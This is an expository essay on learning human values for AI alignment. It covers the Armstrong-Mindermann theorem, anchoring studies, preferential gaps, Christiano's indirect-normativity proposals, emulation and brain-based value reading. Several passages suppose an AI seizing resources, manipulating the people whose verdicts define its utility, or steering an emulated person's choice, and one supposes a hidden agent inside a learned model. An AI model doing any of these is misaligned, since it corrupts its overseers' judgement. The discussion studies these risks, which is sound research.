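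These pairs are much the same as the three explanations in the table when applied to a single choice of dessert, but they become ridiculous when applied to a whole life. Suppose Marta leaves her umbrella on a train. The greedy pair implies that she wanted to leave it there and that she has never made a mistake. The anti-greedy pair implies that everything she has ever done was a mistake. The indifferent pair implies that she doesn't care what happens to the umbrella or to anything else.

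The proof that these pairs are simple has two steps. Any compatible pair contains enough information to produce the person's policy, since a program only has to run the planner on the reward function. The policy therefore can't be much more complex than any pair that explains it. And given the policy, a few lines of code are enough to construct each degenerate pair. If K stands for complexity, then for every compatible pair (p, R),

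K(degenerate pair) ≤ K(p, R) + c

where c is the length of the additional code. However sensible an explanation of Marta may be, it can't be simpler than the degenerate ones by more than c.

The opposite of her values raises a similar problem. For any planner p, define −p as the planner that treats a reward function R the way p would treat −R. Then (−p)(−R) = p(R) = π. So if (p, R) is a sensible account of Marta, (−p, −R) also predicts everything she does, and it takes only a few more symbols to write down. According to this second account, she hates her friends and dreads her holidays, but has always failed to avoid them. A helper that accepted it would work against everything she cares about.

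These results depend on the programming language. Someone could invent a language in which the character 0 stands for the sensible account of Marta and every other account is enormously long. Simplicity would then give the right answer, but only because the language's inventor already knew it. Armstrong and Mindermann exclude such cases by requiring a "reasonable" language, in which turning a compatible pair into any of the three degenerate pairs, or reversing both of its signs, never adds more than c to its length. Ordinary programming languages seem to meet this condition, since picking the highest reward takes little more than a loop and a comparison. But Armstrong and Mindermann leave it to intuition how small c should be, and nobody has settled what makes a language reasonable in general.

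Other measures of simplicity have similar problems. Counting a program's running time as well as its length doesn't exclude the indifferent pair, which runs about as fast as the policy itself. Limiting only the complexity of the reward function doesn't exclude it either, because its reward is zero everywhere. Limiting only the complexity of the planner doesn't exclude the greedy and anti-greedy pairs, whose planners are very simple. Requiring the planner and the reward function to be about equally complex would exclude all three, but it wouldn't exclude a combination that uses the indifferent pair in some situations and the greedy pair in the rest, which spreads the complexity between planner and reward.

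### What remains a conjecture

The proofs show that a sensible explanation can't be much simpler than the degenerate ones. Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that it is considerably more complex. Proving this would require a formal definition of a sensible explanation, and such a definition would probably solve the original problem.

How badly simplicity fails depends on whether the conjecture is true. Simplicity is commonly turned into probability by halving the odds of a hypothesis for every extra bit in its program. If c is 10 bits, the proven results still allow odds of up to about 1,000 to 1 in favour of the sensible explanation over a degenerate one, which would be good enough for many purposes. But if the sensible explanation needs 100 bits more than the degenerate one, the odds against it are about 10³⁰ to 1. Further observation wouldn't change these odds, because both explanations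 predict the same behaviour.

Armstrong and Mindermann give three informal arguments for the conjecture. The first is that human bias is very detailed. For example, irrelevant numbers can affect how much people will pay for something, and this effect seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. A sensible account of Marta would have to specify how strong each such bias is in her case. Her policy already contains much of this detail, so Armstrong and Mindermann also need to show that a sensible account contains information the policy doesn't. They argue, second, that it does, because someone has to decide which parts of her behaviour are mistakes, and people decide this differently. They cite research in which Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways. In another study, people disagreed about which choices were rational in the Allais paradox, a puzzle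 about gambles, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument. The third argument is that people have studied human rationality for thousands of years without finding a simple rule for separating values from mistakes.

These points make the conjecture plausible. But people could disagree about what counts as a mistake even if a short rule existed that they would all accept once they saw it. The failure to find such a rule so far is weak evidence that none exists.

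### Older versions of the problem

Armstrong and Mindermann connect their theorem to David Hume's argument that nobody can derive what ought to be from what is without an extra assumption. Here "is" corresponds to the person's behaviour and "ought" to her reward function.

In the 1970s the philosophers Donald Davidson and David Lewis studied a related problem, which they called radical interpretation. An interpreter meets a stranger and has to work out what the stranger believes, what he wants and what his words mean, all at once. If the stranger reaches for a glass of salt water, he may want salt water, or he may want fresh water and be mistaken about what is in the glass. Davidson's solution was a principle of charity, under which the interpreter assumes that the stranger's beliefs are coherent and mostly true. Lewis allowed his interpreter to know every physical fact about the stranger,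 and still thought the interpreter needed such principles.

Economists who study revealed preference, which Paul Samuelson developed in the 1940s, usually assume that people choose rationally. This is often a good approximation, but not when people fail at something they could have achieved, since failing doesn't mean they wanted to fail. Even with this assumption, the same choices fit many different preferences unless the economist restricts what people can want. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a shopper who buys ten apples and then two oranges. She may like apples more than oranges, or she may value only that exact sequence of purchases, which is another form of the greedy pair.

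Christiano reached a similar conclusion without the theorem, in a post called *The easy goal inference problem is still hard*. The "easy" problem is to infer what a person wants from a complete table of their behaviour. He argues that human decisions come from a messy set of processes that evolution shaped for reproduction, and are not just good decisions with random noise added. The most likely principled answer to what the brain is optimising would be something like reproductive success, which is not what people want a machine to pursue for them. He doubts that describing all the ways people fall short of their goals would be easier than describing human behaviour completely. He also thinks that progress in cognitive science is more likely to show that the question was never well defined than to solve the problem.

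### Preferences that may not exist until someone asks

Armstrong and Mindermann assume that Marta has a true reward function, even if her behaviour can't reveal it. Some psychologists and philosophers doubt that people have settled preferences of this kind.

In an experiment reported in *Coherent Arbitrariness*, Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec (2003) showed 55 business students six products, including wine, chocolates and a cordless keyboard, with an average retail price of about $70. The students first said whether they would buy each product at a price equal to the last two digits of their social security number. They then gave the highest price they would pay. Any answer could lead to a real purchase, so they had a reason to answer honestly.

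Students whose random number was above the median offered between 57 and 107 per cent more than the others, depending on the product. For the keyboard, the 20 per cent of students with the highest numbers offered $56 on average, and the 20 per cent with the lowest offered $16. For one of the wines, the averages were $27.91 and $8.64. Because the numbers were random, *Tom Sawyer and the construction of value* treats the two groups as having identical tastes. It concludes that the same person might value an item at $10 or at $30, depending on an accident such as the number she saw first.

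Yet the students' answers were also orderly. More than 95 per cent of them valued the keyboard above a cordless trackball, and the better wine above the ordinary one. Ariely and colleagues suggest that people often start with only a vague range of acceptable prices, and that their first decision may be arbitrary, but they remember it and make later decisions consistent with it. For example, someone who has just agreed to pay $25 for an ordinary bottle will offer more than $25 for a rare one. A machine that observed only the later decisions could easily fit a reward function to them, but nothing in those decisions would show that a random number had partly determined them.

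Experience with a product didn't remove the effect. In another experiment, 132 people at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology listened to 30 seconds of a high-pitched scream. The researchers asked some of them whether they would hear it again for 10 cents, and others whether they would for 50 cents. When the participants then set their own prices for sounds of various lengths, the first group asked for about 40 cents on average and the second for about 60. The gap did not close over nine rounds, although everyone knew what the noise was like. Auctions didn't correct the prices either. When people bid against each other in small groups, the bids within each group moved closer together, but the groups that had started with a figure of $1 earned an average of 59 cents per sound, compared with 8 cents for those that had started with 10 cents.

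Later researchers have disputed how strong and how common this effect is. Fudenberg, Levine and Maniadis (2012), in *On the Robustness of Anchoring Effects in WTP and WTA Experiments*, tried to reproduce the first experiment with students at the University of California, Los Angeles. They asked 79 students for the lowest price at which they would sell various products. The correlations between these prices and a random number ranged from −0.108 to 0.207, compared with 0.319 to 0.516 in the original experiment. A second group, who gave buying prices as in the original, showed almost no correlation. The same method applied to lotteries produced no effect. Fudenberg and colleagues had changed some details, including the products and the setting, but if those changes explain the difference, the original effect is less general than it seemed.

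The wider evidence is also mixed. *Robustness of anchoring effects on preferential judgments* notes that irrelevant numbers reliably influence people's answers to factual questions, and that a replication in 36 samples found even stronger effects than the original study. Replications with product prices have been inconsistent. Li, Maniadis and Sedikides (2020), in *Anchoring in Economics*, reviewed 53 studies of buying and selling prices and observed strong effects in the early studies but weaker and less consistent effects in the later ones. However, Uri, Joe and Leif (2013), in *Forthcoming in the American Economic Review*, a post on the blog Data Colada, argue that the results of one supposed failure to replicate were entirely consistent with the original.

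Even if the original results are right, they don't show that people have no preferences. The random numbers changed how much money people asked for or offered, but had little effect on how they ranked things. In one of the noise experiments, participants ranked the sound among other annoyances, such as just missing a bus, and the number they started with made no significant difference to their rankings. An assistant could therefore learn that Marta prefers the keyboard to the trackball. It would have more trouble learning how much of her money to spend on a keyboard, because she may not have a settled answer.

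### When values have no common scale

Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues argue more generally against treating preferences as basic. In their view, people construct preferences from reasons and values when they have to choose. A person first evaluates the options in several ways, for example by how honest, healthy or beautiful each one is. She then tries to weigh these evaluations against each other, and then decides what to do. A record of her decisions doesn't show the reasons behind them, so it gives little guidance when she faces a new kind of choice.

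Sometimes the second stage fails. Someone may have to choose between staying in a democratic country, where she is at severe risk of poverty, and moving to a country that offers material security but no political freedom. She may have strong reasons for each and no common scale on which to compare them. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues call this a *preferential gap*. Neither option is better for her, but they aren't equally good either. If they were equally good, a small improvement to one, such as a slightly larger flat in the new country, would make it the better option. With a preferential gap, she could still be undecided after that improvement.

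A reward function can't represent a gap, because it gives each option a number, and either two numbers are equal or one is larger. Some evidence that gaps exist comes from experiments by Cettolin and Riedl, which Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite. *Beyond Preference-based Value-alignment* (Li, 2026) reports that about half of the participants made choices inconsistent with standard models of rational preference. But people can also choose inconsistently because they are careless or confused.

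Preferential gaps cause a different problem from the one in the theorem. The right assumption about how Marta decides could help a machine find her true reward function, but if she has no preference between two lives, she has no such function to find. The assistance game assumes that she knows her own θ, but in this case no value of θ would be correct. Her regret would also be undefined, since there would be no true reward function to measure it against. Asking her might not help, because she might form a preference to answer, as the students seem to have done with prices.

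Machines may still be able to learn something about what people value. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest replacing the single reward with several numbers, one for each kind of value, so that some pairs of options remain unranked. An assistant using this model could act when all of Marta's values favour the same option and leave other decisions to her. But it would still need to infer those values from some evidence, and the theorem would apply to each value.

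### Whether shared assumptions are enough

One reply to all these arguments is that people understand each other fairly well. If Marta pulls at a door marked "push", anyone watching can tell that she wants to get in. *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents* (Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues, 2020) points out that people can infer what someone is trying to do even when that person fails. The paper's computer model also infers goals from failed attempts, by assuming that the person plans only part of the way ahead, acts, and then plans again.

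Armstrong and Mindermann agree that people can judge what others value. Since the theorem applies to human observers too, they conclude that people who reach the same judgements about others must share assumptions that they didn't learn from observation. They call these *normative assumptions*, which include beliefs about what people are likely to want and what counts as roughly rational behaviour.

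Marta's dessert shows how much depends on them. Suppose a machine starts out thinking that she is equally likely to prefer cake or fruit. To learn from her choice, it needs the probability of her policy given each possible reward function:

P(π | R) = Σ P(π | R, p) P(p)

The sum runs over all planners, and P(p) is the probability the machine assigns to each planner before it sees any behaviour. Suppose it assigns a 99 per cent probability to her choosing what she likes and 1 per cent to her choosing exactly wrongly. After she takes one slice of cake, it assigns a 99 per cent probability to her liking cake. If it starts with equal probabilities for the two ways of choosing, the slice doesn't change the probability that she likes cake. If it starts with the original probabilities reversed, it assigns a 99 per cent probability to her liking fruit after the same slice. A second slice doesn't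 change the result in any of these cases.

Assistance games also rely on a normative assumption. Marta's attempts to teach her assistant are informative only if the assistant assumes that she acts to increase the reward they share. Nothing in her behaviour could prove this assumption, although it seems reasonable.

Armstrong and Mindermann propose finding a small set of normative assumptions and building them into machines, in the hope that a machine could then infer the rest from enough data. One obvious candidate is to count something as a mistake if the person says it was one. But what people say about their own values and mistakes can depend on how the questions are worded, or even on their order, so someone would still have to choose which of Marta's answers to believe.

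Another candidate is to look at how a decision comes about. In Armstrong and Mindermann's example, Alice is playing poker against Bob and has a very strong hand. Bob could beat her only if he held two particular cards, but he is playing very confidently. Alice calls his bet. She may want to win money and have calculated from the cards that she probably will. Or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win, and have concluded from his confidence that he has the better hand. The two goals are opposites here, but they lead to the same action.

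If Alice were a computer program, an observer could look at her code. If she wanted money, the code would estimate her chance of winning from the cards and call if it was above one half. If she wanted to please Bob, the code would estimate her chance from his behaviour and call if it was below one half. But the observer would have to assume that a variable called "chance of winning" stands for the chance of winning. A human brain has no such labels, and whether brain data could replace them is a separate question. The example shows what a normative assumption might look like, but Armstrong and Mindermann don't offer a set of assumptions that would be enough for a real person.

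A more practical reply is that machines can learn values well enough with modest assumptions. Christiano accepts this for narrow tasks, such as driving from one place to another, where people behave more or less rationally and a simple model of error is about right. He doubts that such assumptions would work for designing a city or running a company, where decisions affect many areas of life.

Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues are more optimistic. They recommend assuming *resource rationality*, which means that people make sensible use of limited time, memory and attention. A habit, for instance, may be a good way to avoid the effort of planning. A machine that assumed this could treat quick decisions as weaker evidence than careful ones. They suggest the assumption might avoid the problem Armstrong and Mindermann found with simplicity.

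Assuming that people use their effort well would make some of the strange explanations of Marta's behaviour less likely. If she always chose exactly wrongly, she would have to work out which dessert was best and then avoid it, which wastes effort. The explanation that she cares about nothing and acts on reflex is believable when the cake is in front of her, but less so if she walks across town in the rain to buy it, since she would have no reason to go. The greedy explanation, that she wants to do exactly what she does at every moment, is harder to exclude because acting that way would take very little thought. To reject it, a machine also needs some idea of what people tend to want, so that it can conclude that Marta didn't want to leave her umbrella on the train.

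Armstrong and Mindermann also argue that many human biases may be a sensible use of limited resources only in the environment where people evolved. Working out which biases these are, and what they were good for, would be extremely difficult. It would also require assuming that people's goals roughly match what evolution optimises for, which they clearly don't.

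## The case for asking an emulated person

Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem is a problem for anyone who wants to divide Marta's behaviour into values and mistakes. Five years earlier, Christiano had proposed a way to avoid this. Someone would define a model of Marta, give it a very long time to think about what is worth wanting, and have the machine pursue whatever the model decided. The philosopher Nick Bostrom calls this kind of approach *indirect normativity*. EA Forum's *Indirect normativity* describes it as specifying an AI's values by reference to something else, such as what a rational agent would value under idealised conditions, instead of stating them directly.

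### From a record to a definition

Christiano (2012), in *A formalization of indirect normativity*, made the idea precise enough to serve as a mathematical definition. Applied to Marta, it has four steps:

1. Put Marta in an isolated room, and record everything that reaches her there and everything she does in response.
2. Define her model, M, as the simplest program that fits the record.
3. Place M in a simulated setting, with an extremely powerful computer and a very long time to think.
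4. Let M's final output define *utility*, written U, which is what the machine should try to make as large as possible.

If Marta's inputs were x₁, x₂ and so on, and her responses were y₁, y₂ and so on, then

M = the shortest program that responds to x₁, …, xᵢ with yᵢ, for every i

U = the final output of M in the simulated setting

U has an exact definition, but nobody can calculate it. No general method exists for finding the shortest program that fits a record, and no existing computer could simulate centuries of thought. *Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* (2023) compares U with the number of primes below 2 to the power of 2¹⁰⁰. Nobody will ever count them, but mathematicians know that about one in every 9 × 10²⁹ numbers below that limit is prime.

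A machine could estimate U in a similar way, by reasoning about M without running it. It might not know what Marta's model would conclude about art but still be confident that she wouldn't want it to kill everyone. Christiano hoped that if people can reason about what this process would produce, an equally capable AI could too, partly by watching people or asking them. The machine could therefore start with modest hardware. One reader of the proposal worried that a machine that later needed a precise value for U might seize enormous resources to compute it.

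Christiano did not think the definition adequately solved the problem of controlling AI. He claimed only that it was the first precisely specified goal he knew of that would not obviously lead to terrible consequences if a machine pursued it without restrictions. Such definitions still matter to some researchers. The Alignment Research Center, which Christiano founded, lists "something to align to" among the things its research needs, and would accept a mathematically well-defined function even if it were slow and impractical.

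*Implementing our considered judgment* describes a related but less demanding method. A program answers questions by predicting what a person would say, and asks the person herself 1 per cent of the time, at random. If Marta's assistant had 1,000 questions, she would answer about ten of them. The program can't identify those ten in advance, so it has to try to predict every answer accurately. This saves her effort, but on its own it gives the machine only her ordinary judgement, not the judgement she would reach after centuries of thought.

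### Letting Marta interpret herself

Under Christiano's proposal, M can interpret Marta's behaviour, so the machine does not have to choose among the three explanations of why Marta takes cake. It only needs to know what M would say after long reflection. M may realise that she eats cake out of habit and conclude that dessert hardly matters to her. If she has no settled preference between two ways of living, she can take a century to form one, or define U so that both remain possible.

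The emulated person could also work on unanswered philosophical questions. In *Indirect decision theory*, Christiano discusses leaving even the theory of rational choice to an AI, and is not convinced that people have to finish it first.

The theorem still holds, because M's final output is only more behaviour. The proposal avoids the problem by making a normative assumption, that her conclusions after long reflection are the ones that count. This is much simpler than a complete list of human biases, and many people would find it reasonable. But *On the limits of idealized values* argues that a person's hypothetical selves can't tell her what to value unless she chooses to let them. Marta might respect what her model concluded after 500 years alone with a computer, and still see no reason to live by it.

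Because M does the interpreting, her mistakes become part of the answer, and the machine has no independent standard by which to correct them. If she convinces herself of something foolish in her second century and never reconsiders it, the foolish idea goes into U. Even a small risk of this adds up over time. If she had a 0.1 per cent chance each year of permanently adopting a serious error, she would have about a 63 per cent chance of doing so within 1,000 years. She might reduce the risk by using her computer to check her reasoning, or by creating other minds to argue with, but she would have to do this competently. One early reader pointed out that the scheme would fail with a village fool, and asked how anyone could know that a reasonably intelligent person was intelligent enough.

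### Christiano's later versions

Christiano later moved the deliberation out of the simulation. In one version, real people have the time and safety to think however they like, and can review everything the AI received and did. After a very long time, they score its conduct from −1 to 1, and that score is the AI's utility. A score of 0 means that nothing morally relevant happened. Christiano hopes that even if the AI is very unsure what people will eventually want, it will protect them, keep their options open, and do what they ask once they have made up their minds.

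Christiano gave two main reasons for the change. An AI might be capable enough to gain power and still be unable to reason about something as abstract as the output of M. The definition also relied on people whose circumstances were quite unlike those of any real person, and such people might reach bad conclusions. An AI that protects real people already has to make predictions about them and their surroundings. He would also like to avoid having anyone deliberate while knowing that she is a hypothetical person whose job is to define utility.

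But the AI can influence real people, so if only their final verdict mattered, it could get a high score by changing them. Christiano tentatively suggests adding a check at short intervals, such as every hour. At each check, people consider how they have changed and estimate how much of what they valued has been lost. The AI's utility is the product of the fractions that remain and a final score between 0 and 1 for how good the outcome is.

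Multiplying the hourly scores gives brief disasters more weight than averaging would. Suppose the AI replaced Marta with an obedient robot in one hour of a year, and scored perfectly in the other 8,759. The average score would be 0.9999, but the product would be zero. Multiplying also makes the scheme very sensitive to small errors. If Marta judged that she lost 0.01 per cent of what she valued every hour, only about 42 per cent would remain after a year. Christiano expects the hourly losses to be far smaller, but thinks this way of combining the scores has many problems.

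The check works only if the person checking understands everything the AI understands about its effect on people, so this version depends on a solution to *eliciting latent knowledge* (ELK), the problem of getting an AI to report truthfully what it knows. People's interests may also distort the final verdict. If Marta discovers that something went badly wrong in her past, she might prefer to keep quiet, because reporting it could lead the AI to choose a different course of events in which she never becomes the person she is now. Christiano did not have an answer to this.

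The change also affects how much people have to think through for themselves. A contributor to *How is ARC planning to use ELK* argues that people should decide when and how AI takes part in moral deliberation, without competition rushing them into it.

### Is an emulation enough, and is it necessary?

*Alignment as uploading with more steps*, a post from 2025, gives emulation a more central role. It starts from a thought experiment in which someone scans Marta's brain and runs the copy faster than the original. The copy would be more capable than Marta and would probably still care about what happened to her. So a more capable agent can, at least in principle, be well aligned with a less capable one. The author suspects that emulation may be essentially the only way to achieve this.

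The post divides this view into four claims, two about whether an emulation is sufficient and two about whether it is necessary. *Weak sufficiency* is the claim that a typical emulation would care at least a little about its original. If Marta's emulation became the most powerful agent in the world, it would protect her and try to improve her life, and it would not want any successor to harm her. The author is confident of this but offers little support for it, except that they have never seen a good argument against it. The claim also assumes that the emulation is treated decently, since one run 10,000 times faster than everything around it might go insane.

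*Strong sufficiency* is the claim that near-perfect alignment is possible, to the point where the emulation serves its original's wishes and gives no special weight to its own. The author thinks this is roughly true of some people and not of others. Marta's emulation would remember wanting to spend the summer with her friends, and might reasonably ask which of the two should go. The two would also become less alike as they had different experiences, so the emulation would have to keep studying the original Marta to know what she wanted.

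Some readers of the post thought value drift would undermine even the weak claim. One said that his values had changed in ten years at normal speed, and that he could imagine himself hundreds of years on with values that horrified him. The author replied that people usually endorse such changes and feel protective towards their younger selves. That gives some reason to expect that an emulation would not kill its original, but less reason to trust it with the original's plans for the next thousand years.

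*Weak necessity* is the claim that, in practice, it is very hard to build an agent that is smarter than a typical person and aligned with her unless it contains an emulation of her in some form. The post gives the example of an assistance game in which Marta's assistant might have a hundred robot bodies and face decisions she has never considered. The assistant doesn't need to know details such as how she bends her wrist when she flosses. But to predict what she would want in those situations, it may need a more and more detailed model of her, until the model amounts to an emulation. If so, both proposed sources of evidence would involve an emulation, because a successful assistance game would slowly upload the person being assisted.

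This is plausible for a machine with very broad responsibilities, but nobody has shown where a detailed model becomes an emulation. AssistanceZero used a far cruder model of people to help them build houses, which suggests that narrower jobs don't require an emulation. One reader objected that any powerful machine dealing with people would model them accurately, aligned or not. The author replied that the claim is about machines that use the model at the core of their decisions, and conceded that some of the ideas were loose.

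*Strong necessity* is the claim that a perfectly aligned successor must be an emulation. The author finds it "reasonably plausible", and argues that a person's values may be about as complicated as her mind, so working out what she values in a new case requires running something very like her mind. Many values also refer to the person who holds them. The author, for example, wants to spend the next ten thousand years solving mathematical problems, and would not be satisfied if something else solved them. An emulation could at least partly satisfy that wish, unlike an unrelated machine.

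None of this has been proved. The author would like to see a theorem showing that an aligned agent must contain a model of the person it serves. Even that theorem might not establish strong necessity, since a model can be much less detailed than an emulation.

The post considers several possible counterexamples:

- **Altruists.** Someone who cared equally about everyone might be well aligned with other people like her, none of whom is her copy. The author accepts this as a potential counterexample, but suspects that each of them would build a slightly different ideal world.
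- **Parents.** Parents care about their children without being copies of them. The author replies that parents also shape their children's values, which makes the two appear better aligned than they are, and that parents have detailed mental models of their children anyway.
- **Friends.** Close friends are partly aligned. In the author's view, friends are close to the extent that they can simulate each other's thoughts, so this example supports the claim.
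- **A confined machine.** People might keep a very capable AI isolated and use it only for tasks they can check, such as proving theorems. It could serve them without any model of their values. The author accepts that a slightly smarter confined agent is probably a counterexample to strong necessity, but doubts that anyone could verify it was no smarter than expected.

The replies about parents and friends fit the weak claim better than the strong one. If a parent can look after a child using a good mental model of the child, a machine may be able to look after Marta using something well short of an emulation, even if it never serves her perfectly.

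Another objection is that a perfectly aligned successor might have to be something other than an emulation. There may be correct ways of turning vague wishes into definite preferences that many people are incapable of discovering, or would never bother to look for, and an emulation of such a person would have the same limits. The author replied that only some emulations would need to succeed, and that people could choose the first few for their philosophical ability. The critic answered that a group chosen this way would not be representative of humanity, and would probably contain far too many atheists, for example.

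### The simplest model may not be Marta

All of this assumes that the emulation really emulates Marta. A brain scan could be inaccurate, and under Christiano's definition, the shortest program that fits Marta's record might not be a model of her at all.

Christiano (2011), in *Hazards for formal specifications*, examined this before he published the proposal. Suppose a direct description of Marta's brain takes a trillion bits, while a description of the laws of physics, the starting state of the universe and the location of her room takes a million. The shortest program would then simulate the whole universe and read off what she did. The simulation would include Marta, but the program would provide no way to take her out and put her in a quiet room with a computer.

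Worse, the program might describe a world where another, far more powerful agent is simulating the experiment. That agent could reproduce every response in Marta's record and then, once its output defined utility, say whatever served its own goals. Recording more behaviour wouldn't expose the agent, because it could keep giving Marta's responses until the recording stopped.

A related worry is that minds are fragile, so a slightly wrong model of one would be useless. Christiano argues that fragility makes a person easier to specify, because if a small error ruins the model's predictions, a few observations are enough to reject it. This is a good answer to accidental errors, but it doesn't help against a program that matches the record perfectly and behaves differently afterwards. Changing the measure of simplicity may remove some of these hazards, but no change seems to remove them all. A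 scan avoids the search for a shortest program but requires scanning technology, and Christiano's later versions avoid the search by using real people.

### Influence from outside

A machine that learns values by asking questions may be able to influence the answers. Armstrong (2015), in *Motivated Value Selection*, points out that it could choose whom to ask, wait until they were tired, or use leading questions and deliberately ambiguous language. In Christiano's 2012 proposal, the emulated person is in a hypothetical room and receives no messages from the machine, which seems to rule out such influence.

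Participants in the LessWrong discussion of *Formalizing value extrapolation*, Christiano's post about the proposal, found a less direct route. Before M settles on U, she may use her powerful computer to simulate the machine and see what it would do with that definition. If she discovers that it would pursue one definition carefully and another recklessly, her choice will depend on how the machine behaves. A machine that can work this out has a reason to behave in whatever way would lead her to choose a definition that is easy to satisfy.

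One participant replied that M should take no input and should not run the machine inside the simulation. She would need the same care with any other dangerous program, so this adds no new kind of risk. Christiano thought that she would eventually let the machine in, once she was powerful enough to do so safely, because that is how she would control it. Both answers depend on M's judgement. The isolation protects her only while she maintains it, and she might be tempted to end it too early.

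### Whom to emulate, for how long and where

Someone has to fill in the definition's details before it can be used, and *Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* argues that these details are ethical choices, even though they look technical. For instance, its author is less charitable and thinks less clearly when hungry, which is a reason to leave hunger out of the model. But knowing what hunger is like may be part of why people care whether others are fed. The designers could let M feel hungry but allow her to make decisions only after she has eaten, but that choice also depends on a view about how people ought to make moral decisions.

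The same is true of her surroundings. Some people think best on a walk, and the critic also does so lying face down on a couch, so M may need legs and somewhere to walk. Someone also has to decide when she should stop. People have argued about right and wrong for thousands of years, but hardly anyone has useful intuitions about whether a simulated person should think for 200 years or 2,000.

These choices would matter much less if careful thinkers all reached the same conclusions. The critique allows that the right answer might be so prominent that anyone would find it given enough time, or that M's moral views might at least become stable. But it argues that this is too uncertain to bet the future on, and no experiment could test it at present.

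A small difference in M's conclusions could have large effects, because the machine will push them to extremes. Suppose Marta values both comfort and freedom, but M's definition mentions only comfort. In most lives people have known, comfort and freedom go together well enough that the definition looks about right. But a machine that maximised comfort could keep everyone in a very comfortable prison. This is an example of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good guide once people or machines optimise for it.

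Whom to emulate may be the hardest choice to defend. One reader of the 2025 post described a chief executive he had met who was charming and seemed to place no moral value on other people. Even a perfect emulation of that man would be dangerous. The post proposes emulating many people, at least ten and eventually perhaps everyone, in the expectation that the decent majority would restrain the others much as they do now. That might work if no single emulation became far more powerful than the rest.

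*Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* favors seeking a consensus among many simulated people. It cites Eliezer Yudkowsky's proposal of *coherent extrapolated volition*, under which a machine would follow what humanity would want if people knew more and had thought longer. The 2025 post's objection is that a simulation of everyone doesn't come with values. Someone has to choose a voting rule and decide how the simulated people may talk to each other, and the result could depend heavily on both choices. Adding people therefore makes the outcome depend less on one person's character but more on the rules for combining their views.

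### What people would owe the emulation

If an emulation of Marta is conscious, running it creates someone who can suffer. The 2012 setting would then be harsh for her, because she would wake up in a simulated room, remembering a home she couldn't return to, with a job that might last for centuries. Marta may have agreed to this before the recording, but it's unclear whether her consent would bind a copy who changed her mind. Restarting the emulation to ask the same question in different words, or switching it off once it answered, would raise similar doubts.

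Poor treatment could also spoil the answer. According to the 2025 post, an emulation forced to work constantly for no reward might turn against its original, and almost anyone's emulation could be tortured into doing so. Whoever runs the emulation therefore has a practical reason to treat it well, even if they doubt that it has any moral claim on them. But that reason no longer applies once they have what they need.

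One reader feared that people would secretly abuse emulations on private servers. He doubted that governments would protect emulations for long, because emulations could not rise up as citizens can. The author agreed that preventing such abuse would be a serious challenge, and expected people to plan extensively for it if the technology came close.

Christiano's original definition may avoid creating anyone, since the machine only has to reason about what M would say. He notes that even existing methods can make well-calibrated predictions about a person while using far less computing power than a human brain. A rough prediction like this probably harms nobody. But another researcher argued that a prediction good enough to rely on for questions of value would have to include decision-making much like the person's own. If that is right, a machine might have to create a mind like Marta's to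 predict M's conclusions accurately enough.

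## The case for reading values directly from the brain

Someone with an emulation of Marta could ask it questions and also look at how it reaches its answers. This is useful because two minds can behave identically but work differently inside. Suppose two people always choose cake over fruit. The first estimates how much she would enjoy each and takes the cake because she expects to enjoy it more. The second expects to enjoy the fruit more, but she reaches for the cake out of habit before that estimate has any effect, so she makes a mistake every time. Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem implies that no record of the second person's choices could reveal this mistake, but a record of her brain activity might.

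A machine would still need a rule to decide which parts of that activity are her values. June Ku, Vanessa Kosoy and Sotala have each proposed one. Ku's and Kosoy's are mathematical definitions that no existing computer could apply in full, while Sotala's is a psychological theory of how the brain stores what it has learned to value.

### Describing the brain as a decision-maker

Ku's project, MetaEthical.AI, defines an ethical goal for an AI in computer code. *Formal Metaethics and Metasemantics for AI Alignment*, which introduces the project, assumes unlimited computing power and a complete causal model of the world and the adult brains in it. Ku thinks whole-brain emulations would probably work in place of the model of the brains.

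The program looks for a *decision algorithm* that the brain is running. This consists of beliefs, preferences and rules for turning them into decisions. To connect it to the physical brain, the program also needs a translation f, which takes any brain state b and gives the matching state of the decision algorithm. If T is what the brain does next and D is what the decision algorithm does next, the translation must satisfy

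f(T(b)) = D(f(b)) for every b

Letting the brain run and then translating its state must give the same result as translating first and then following the algorithm. Suppose f translates Marta's present brain state as "expects to enjoy cake more, and means to choose what she'll enjoy". Her brain must then move to a state that f translates as choosing cake. The same has to hold for states she is never in. If her brain were in a state that f translates as expecting to enjoy fruit more, it would have to move to one that f translates as choosing fruit. This description would fail the test for the person with the cake habit, so the program would need a different one for her.

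Many translations could pass. *New MetaEthical.AI Summary and Q&A at UC Berkeley* lists further criteria, and the program selects the algorithm that best satisfies them. It should:

- compress the brain's behaviour, so that describing the algorithm is much shorter than describing every physical change
- have beliefs that obey the laws of probability
- choose effective means to its goals, including *higher-order* goals about what to value and how to decide
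- explain as much of the brain as possible

These criteria count against the strange explanations of Marta's behaviour. If she wanted fruit and always chose wrongly, she would be very bad at choosing means to her goals. If she acted purely by reflex, the decision algorithm would explain almost nothing. But the criteria can conflict. Treating a forgotten umbrella as something Marta wanted to leave behind makes her look more rational, but it also makes her list of goals longer and odder. The result depends on how much weight each criterion gets. Preferring an interpretation that makes her look rational is itself a normative assumption, close to Davidson's principle of charity.

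Ku treats the preferences found this way as provisional. Marta's *rational utility function* is the one her decision algorithm would arrive at if it made better decisions by its own higher-order standards, without unrelated distortions. (A utility function scores outcomes, much as a reward function scores states and actions.) Ku first tried to extract those standards and apply them directly, but came to think the brain was too messy for that. The later version simulates all the ways Marta might continue from now and combines their utility functions. A continuation counts for more if it is likely, follows her higher-order standards well, and is still recognisably her. For example, a Marta who gave up cake after reflecting on her own standards would count for more than one who gave it up after a head injury.

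One reader asked how to tell a distortion from a value, since the same tendency may be a bias in one person and a taste in another. Ku answered that a distortion is any change in values that doesn't come from satisfying the person's higher-order standards. Changes caused by noise or mere association would usually qualify. Mistakes are then judged by Marta's own standards, which seems better than imposing a list of biases on her. But the program still has to identify those standards correctly among everything else in her brain.

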